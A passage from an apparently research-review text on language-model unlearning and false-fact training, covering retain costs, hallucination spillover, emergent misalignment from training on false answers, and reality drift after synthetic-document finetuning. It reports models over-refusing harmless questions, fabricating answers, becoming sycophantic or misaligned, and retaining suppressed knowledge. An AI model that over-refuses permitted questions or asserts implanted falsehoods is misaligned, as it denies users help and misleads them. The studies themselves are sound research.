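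The model had probably stored the towns separately from the employers. If it had inferred each person's town from their employer, the towns would have taken up almost no extra room, but the number of subjects it could learn fell to about 80,000. Overwriting the employer therefore didn't have to affect the town.

Separate storage can't explain all the results, however. When Iofinova and Alistarh used ROME to change one of two perfectly linked facts, the other changed too about 90% of the time. When they retrained the model on a whole relation using low-rank updates, the model could forget most of the linked relation or keep almost all of it, depending on which layers they changed. Two models could therefore give the same new answer to the trained question and still differ greatly in how much of the linked relation they had kept.

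### Networks whose weights can be read

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used simple two-layer networks. Each network receives a list of true-or-false variables and must output whether the list satisfies at least one of several rules, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Some neurons in the first layer detect particular rules, and others prevent false positives. The networks are simple enough that anyone can see from the weights whether a rule is still there.

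The researchers made the networks forget one rule in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. In the second, called a "task vector", they trained the network further on the rule, measured how the weights changed, and moved the original weights in the opposite direction. In the third, they trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on examples that didn't involve the rule. They chose settings that stopped the network from detecting that rule but still let it detect the others.

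They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 rounds and recorded when each could again detect the rule 80% of the time. The table covers rules that share no variables. A distance of 0 means the weights for the forgotten rule have the same pattern as before, and a distance of 1 means the two patterns are unrelated.

| Method | Distance from the original weights | Rounds, trained on the forgotten rule | Rounds, trained on other rules only |
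|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 37, but 54% of runs never got there |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs never got there |
| New network | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | No run got there |

After gradient ascent and the task vector, the rule was still plainly visible in the weights. Those methods had inhibited it, while the new network had never learned it. Because these networks can only answer yes or no, making the right answer less likely is much the same as teaching the wrong one, so the gradient ascent result is also some evidence about counterfactual tuning.

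When the researchers trained on the forgotten rule itself, the new network took only about twice as long to learn it as the others. Training on other rules distinguished the new network from the rest much more clearly, which supports the design of Deeb and Roger's retraining test. Learning can also be slow for reasons unrelated to ignorance. When the researchers trained the new network on all the rules together, it had still not learned the missing one after 60 rounds, perhaps because its weights had settled into a pattern that left little room for another rule.

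Kodama and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning restored the rule by accident. They split each change in the weights into a part along the line of the erasure and a part perpendicular to it. For the task vector, the part along that line averaged at least 91% of the change's total length. Random changes would average only about 30% to 40% in so few dimensions. Training on other rules therefore seems to push the weights back towards their values before the erasure.

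### From small models to large ones

These small networks prove that a model can learn to give a new answer and keep the old information. We can't infer from them how often this happens in a large language model. Behemoth's model is nearly full and was trained on facts in very simple artificial sentences, and a single rule in a two-layer network is simpler still. A large model may have been trained on thousands of different wordings of the facts about the WHO's founding.

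Rathi and Radford repeated their comparison on models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger models, whether filtered or unlearned, needed less retraining, relative to their pretraining, to match an ordinary model. The amount fell faster for models unlearned with RMU than for filtered ones. If that trend continues, results from small models would underestimate how much more easily a large unlearned model recovers knowledge than a large filtered model learns it.

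The size of the difference also depends on how thoroughly the comparison model's training data was filtered. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed 13 times less text to recover than a model trained on data with medical words removed. It needed only 1.5 times less than a model trained without documents classed as medical. Removing those documents leaves medical sentences in other documents, so that model had probably learned some medicine already.

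## What each kind of training spreads to unrelated questions

If training changed only the model's date for the WHO's founding, other answers should change only where that date matters, such as the organization's age in 2000. The model should still say that Pac-Man came out in 1980. But training may also have taught the model a habit that would show up on unrelated questions. The model might decline to say when Pac-Man came out after refusal training, or make up a year after counterfactual tuning.

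Such a habit can change a model's answer without deleting the fact behind it. Nobody tried to remove the Pac-Man date, so if the model now declines to give it, the date is probably still stored. The same habit could explain why the model doesn't give the WHO's founding year, but the training could have deleted that year as well as teaching the habit. Training can also damage a model in general, so that it gets unrelated questions wrong without having learned any habit.

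### The cost of forgetting a famous person

Ye and colleagues compared seven methods using the 200 public figures and the questions from RWKU. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct against one person at a time. Refusal training used questions about the person, and basic counterfactual tuning used invented passages. They then tested each model on the person and on facts it was supposed to keep.

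To compare methods that forget different amounts, they defined

retain cost = (accuracy lost on the retain set) / (accuracy lost on the forget set)

Llama began with 92.3% accuracy on the forget set and 92.1% on the retain set. Counterfactual tuning lowered these to 62.4% and 53.2%, drops of 29.9 and 38.9 points, so the model lost 1.30 points on the retain set for each point it lost on the forget set. Refusal training lowered accuracy by 40.6 points on the forget set and 17.9 on the retain set, a ratio of 0.44.

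The table gives the retain cost of all seven methods and their scores on HaluEval, a test of hallucination (stating made-up things as fact). A higher score means less hallucination.

| Method | Retain cost, Llama | Retain cost, Mistral | HaluEval, Llama | HaluEval, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent (suppression) | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.657 | 0.772 |
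| NPO (suppression) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| DPO with refusals as the wanted answers | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| Counterfactual tuning on passages | 1.30 | 1.60 | 0.382 | 0.706 |
| DPO with false passages as the wanted answers | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| AltPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.454 | 0.566 |

A retain cost above 1 means the model lost more of what it was meant to keep than of what it was meant to forget. The two sets of questions aren't equally hard, because only the forget set includes prompts designed to get around the training. Even so, a method that replaced only one person's biography could not have produced a retain cost above 1.

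The ratio can also mislead. On Mistral, counterfactual tuning lowered accuracy on the retain set by 0.235, slightly less than the 0.250 lost to refusal training. Its ratio was still three times as high because it removed much less of what it was meant to remove (0.147, against 0.501 for refusal training). But on Llama, counterfactual tuning did more than twice as much damage to retained facts as refusal training. The objectives that Ye and colleagues describe have no term to protect the retain set, so a developer who added one might see less damage from either method.

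After refusal training, the models stopped giving some of the facts they were meant to keep, mainly when tested with questions, the format used in that training. They did better when they had to fill in a blank. A model that had lost a fact should fail in both formats, so the models seem to have kept most of these facts and to be over-refusing, which means declining questions that the training was never meant to cover.

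### Making things up about other subjects

Llama's HaluEval score fell from 0.708 to 0.382 with counterfactual tuning but rose to 0.851 with refusal training. Ye and colleagues call the drop "hallucination spillover". They argue that training on many false statements teaches a model to fabricate, just as training on many refusals teaches it to refuse.

A model that declines to answer can't say anything false, and Ye and colleagues suspect that over-refusal raised the refusal-trained model's HaluEval score. The rise probably doesn't mean that the model became more truthful, so the gap between 0.382 and 0.851 overstates the difference in truthfulness between the two models. Comparing the counterfactually tuned model with the original is fairer, and the drop from 0.708 to 0.382 is still large.

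In Mistral, though, refusal training lowered the HaluEval score from 0.819 to 0.764, and DPO with refusals lowered it to 0.715, almost as far as counterfactual tuning on passages did (0.706). Only the two preference-based methods that train towards false answers lowered it much further. So a model can become less reliable on HaluEval without training on any false statements, and whatever causes that may also explain some of the drop after counterfactual tuning.

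Ye and colleagues also divide the drop in the HaluEval score by the amount of forgetting. For counterfactual tuning on Llama, this gives 0.326 / 0.299 = 1.09, although they report 1.235. The ratio has the same weakness as retain cost, since a method that forgets little will score badly on it.

HaluEval consists of user queries and ChatGPT responses that people labelled as accurate or hallucinated. A low score may therefore partly reflect a poorer ability to judge existing answers, not only a tendency to make up false ones.

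A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but an invented answer looks like any other answer. Ye and colleagues also think over-refusal is easier to repair, because a developer can partly train it away with examples of harmless questions.

### False documents that contradict each other

The large damage that counterfactual tuning does to answers on unrelated questions may come partly from badly made training data. In many versions of the method, a language model writes each false passage separately, so one passage may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in Tokyo. Passages can also conflict without contradicting each other directly. If one changes King's father and another changes his grandfather, together they may describe an impossible family.

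Training computes a gradient for each passage, the direction in which the weights should move to make that passage more probable. Ye and colleagues compared pairs of gradients using cosine similarity, which is negative when two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. Fewer than 10% of pairs had a negative similarity among true passages about a person, compared with nearly half among the separately written false passages. The false passages therefore often moved the weights in conflicting directions.

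To remove the contradictions, the researchers listed a person's attributes, such as birthplace and education, and had a language model replace them with a consistent set of false ones. If the birthplace became Beijing, the country became China. They then generated 500 passages from this false profile and discarded any that didn't match it. The average similarity rose to 0.694, with almost no negative pairs.

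They trained Llama on mixtures of the two kinds of passage. Lower accuracy on the forget set means more forgetting.

| Share of consistent passages | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 |

Fully consistent profiles lowered accuracy on the forget set from 0.488 to 0.376. Mixtures with up to 90% consistent passages did not lower it, so a few contradictory passages were enough to cancel the benefit. The mixtures did help with retained facts, where accuracy rose from 0.572 to 0.634 at 90%. If we assume the starting accuracies given earlier, the retain cost falls from about 0.80 with no consistent passages to 0.69 at 90% and 0.65 at 100%, which is still higher than for refusal training.

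Training on contradictory answers isn't always harmful either. AltPO trains on several different false answers to the same question, yet of the three counterfactual methods, it reduced performance on the retain set the least on both models. It also directly lowers the probability of the true answer, which may matter more.

This should make us cautious about experiments in which false data failed. Random Incorrect Answer left most of the true answers in place, but that may be because its training sentences contradict each other by design, not because they are false. SDF avoids most of this problem by describing a single false world. But lower accuracy on the forget set isn't the same as deletion. The HaluEval scores also come from the contradictory passages, so we don't know whether a consistent profile would reduce fabrication too.

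### Training a model against what it knows

Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning a model on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can lead it to give harmful replies on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning on harmless false answers could have the same effect.

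The researchers used questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote a wrong answer to each question and then rewrote it three times, making it more wrong each time. The researchers sorted the answers into five sets by how wrong they were. One mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the worst had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on each set and then asked it open questions unrelated to the training. For arithmetic, 4% of replies were misaligned after training on the mildest errors and over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the more the original model disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned the trained model was.

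They also gave the trained models new questions from the same subject. The models wrote answers about as wrong as the ones in their training data. But when the researchers listed six possible answers and compared the probabilities of their letters, the models still gave the highest probability to the true one. The training hadn't included false answers to these questions, and the models could evidently still access the true answers, so the training must have taught a habit of answering wrongly. A probe gave a less clear result, because it distinguished the false answers from true ones less well as the training data became more wrong.

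For deletion, the more relevant experiment changed one fact at a time. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose twelve facts that the model firmly held, such as the United Kingdom's vote in 2016 to leave the European Union. They produced two sets of answers for each false version:

- For the "instructed-false" set, a system prompt told the model writing the answers to answer incorrectly on this subject, always on the basis of the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false.
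- For the "immersive-false" set, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, with the events that followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

These prompts were removed before training, so the model saw only ordinary questions and answers. In both cases, it learned to state the false fact. Training on a matching set of true answers did not change the rate of misalignment.

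On one set of test questions, the instructed-false models gave more misaligned replies than the immersive-false models for all twelve facts. On the other set, they did so for eleven facts and tied on one about mitochondria. The gap was widest for the facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for one about the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

The researchers explain this by how much of the original belief survived. They measured it with a truth probe:

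surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts)

The probe's score is positive when it favours the true fact and negative when it favours the false version. Among the instructed-false models, those with higher scores were more misaligned. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other. The Pluto model was an exception, as it was more misaligned than its score predicted. Most of the immersive-false models had negative scores.

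If this relationship holds, misalignment on unrelated questions could be a warning sign of a correction behaviour. Low misalignment would be much weaker evidence of deletion, because the surviving-belief score compares the true fact only with the implanted one, as do the truth probes described earlier.

The two sets of answers may differ in other ways besides how believable they made the false fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the answers along directions in the original model's activations that correspond to character traits. The instructed-false answers scored higher on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) than the immersive-false answers for all seven facts they checked. They can't rule out that the instruction to assert a claim without qualification affected the answers. Misalignment also rose more slowly in the immersive-false models at the same level of surviving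 belief, so belief can't be the only difference.

It may also matter that the training text didn't include the instruction. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model with an instruction to pretend, it didn't adopt the false facts, probably because it could connect the false answers to the instruction. Without that instruction, the model may instead learn to be the kind of assistant that says false things.

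Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, not SDF or refusal training, so we can't yet say whether a model trained to claim ignorance of something it knows would change in a similar way.

### Telling real things from invented ones

SDF shows a different kind of spread. Its documents often mention people, companies and studies that don't exist, and treat them all as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested whether a model trained this way starts to believe in other invented things. They asked questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?", started the answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

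P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The researchers made up the name Tavoxidine, which didn't appear in the training documents. The average score for real things minus the average for invented ones measures how well the model separates them. The researchers call the loss of this separation "reality drift".

Training Qwen3-14B on false facts, such as a deadly eruption of Vesuvius in 2015 and a gold medal for Ed Sheeran in the 100 metres, reduced the separation from 87.3 points to 67.4, averaged over five facts. The separation fell much further, from 87.4 to 31.4, in models trained on documents about an AI system's hidden behaviours. These models gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%.

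In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger used the same test on 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained by SDF on one false fact. They paired 24 invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, with real ones of the same type.

| Model | Separation | Average score, real things | Average score, invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.008 |
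| SDF on one fact | 0.620 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Trained to believe whatever fact is in the prompt | 0.842 | 0.958 | 0.116 |

Training on one false fact was therefore enough to make the model much more likely to accept things that don't exist, but no more likely to reject real ones. The effect was smaller for famous fiction, where the separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, perhaps because the model had already learned that Hogwarts comes from a novel. For orrenite, it can rely only on its tendency to treat unfamiliar names as invented, which the synthetic documents contradict thousands of times.

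The model that takes its facts from the prompt kept more of this ability, even though its training covered about a thousand facts. This may be partly because it could connect the strange content to the marked field. Its training also included ordinary instructions answered by the original model, which may have helped.

Nutter and colleagues found something similar when they put a short marker before every document, as Slocum and colleagues had done. In the models with hidden behaviours, the average score for made-up things dropped from 58.8% to 27.7%, but the marker also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

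### A habit, or damage to the weights

Some of these results could come from general damage to the model. Fine-tuning on a large amount of unusual text can disrupt many weights, which might make the model refuse questions, make up answers and misjudge things regardless of the text's content.

The clearest example comes from Nutter and colleagues, who trained another version of Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI system that cares about animal welfare. The model's score on school-level maths problems fell from 82% to 3%, and it refused 47% of harmless requests that looked unsafe, up from 5%. The documents weren't examples of an assistant refusing requests, so over-refusal can appear without refusal training and doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a habit from refusals. The stronger evidence for such a habit in Ye and colleagues' experiment is that the losses were concentrated in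 the format used for refusal training.

Nutter and colleagues could avoid much of the damage by changing where the training took place. Developers first pretrain a base model, then train it further to act as an assistant. Ordinary SDF starts from the finished assistant. In "grafting", the researchers train the base model on the false documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to the assistant's weights:

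grafted weights = assistant weights + (base weights after SDF − base weights before SDF)

In the false-facts experiment, the grafted model kept a separation of 80.5, losing about a third as much as the model given ordinary SDF. It scored 78.1 on tests of general ability, compared with 78.9 for the original model and 63.6 after ordinary SDF. Its belief in the false facts was somewhat weaker, at 82 compared with 93 after ordinary SDF. Weaker belief doesn't explain the difference in separation, because when the researchers stopped ordinary SDF at a similar level of belief, separation was only 60.3. In the animal-welfare experiment, a model trained on the documents before its assistant training believed what they described but showed almost no drift.

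A model can therefore believe something false without losing track of what is real. Much of the drift comes from applying SDF to a finished assistant. Reality drift is also a poor guide to whether training has deleted knowledge, because two models can hold the same false fact about equally firmly and still differ greatly in how far the training spreads to unrelated questions.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) also found broad effects from narrow training. The training left strong biases in the model's activations, which they could use to identify its subject. They suspect that overfitting causes these biases, and found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the bias.

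General damage doesn't explain everything, though. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and maths stayed within the margin of error while belief in invented things rose from 0.8% to 34%. Those tests may have missed some damage, since they didn't measure how well the model followed instructions or used tools. But general damage should also have lowered the model's belief in real things, and that didn't happen. Nutter and colleagues' linear probe results fit the damage explanation better. In their Qwen models with hidden behaviours, the average probe score for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%.

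The misalignment in *Knowingly Wrong* is also hard to explain by lost knowledge. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked this for two facts, and scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within about one point of the original model's. However, the instructed-false models scored five to eight points lower on instruction following than the models trained on the true versions.

Another explanation is that learning any new fact, true or false, causes errors elsewhere. In one experiment from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on questions left out of the training reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned facts it hadn't known. Accuracy stayed stable when the training contained only facts the model already knew. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists several earlier studies that linked fine-tuning on unknown facts to more hallucination.

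This complicates the comparison between the two kinds of training, because counterfactual tuning gives a model a lot of new information and refusal training gives it almost none. Some of the fabrication that Ye and colleagues measured might therefore have appeared even if they had trained the model on true facts about people it had never heard of. The true versions in *Knowingly Wrong* don't rule this out, because the model already knew those facts. The problem affects the comparison between the instructed-false and immersive-false sets less, since both teach the same new claim.

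Researchers could separate these explanations by writing multiple-choice versions of the retained questions that the model now gets wrong, since nobody tried to remove those facts. If the model picks the correct answers as often as it did before the training, it still knows them but has learned a habit of not giving them. If it picks them less often, the training has damaged the knowledge. The same test on the forget set would then show whether the model has lost more of the targeted facts than this general effect can explain.
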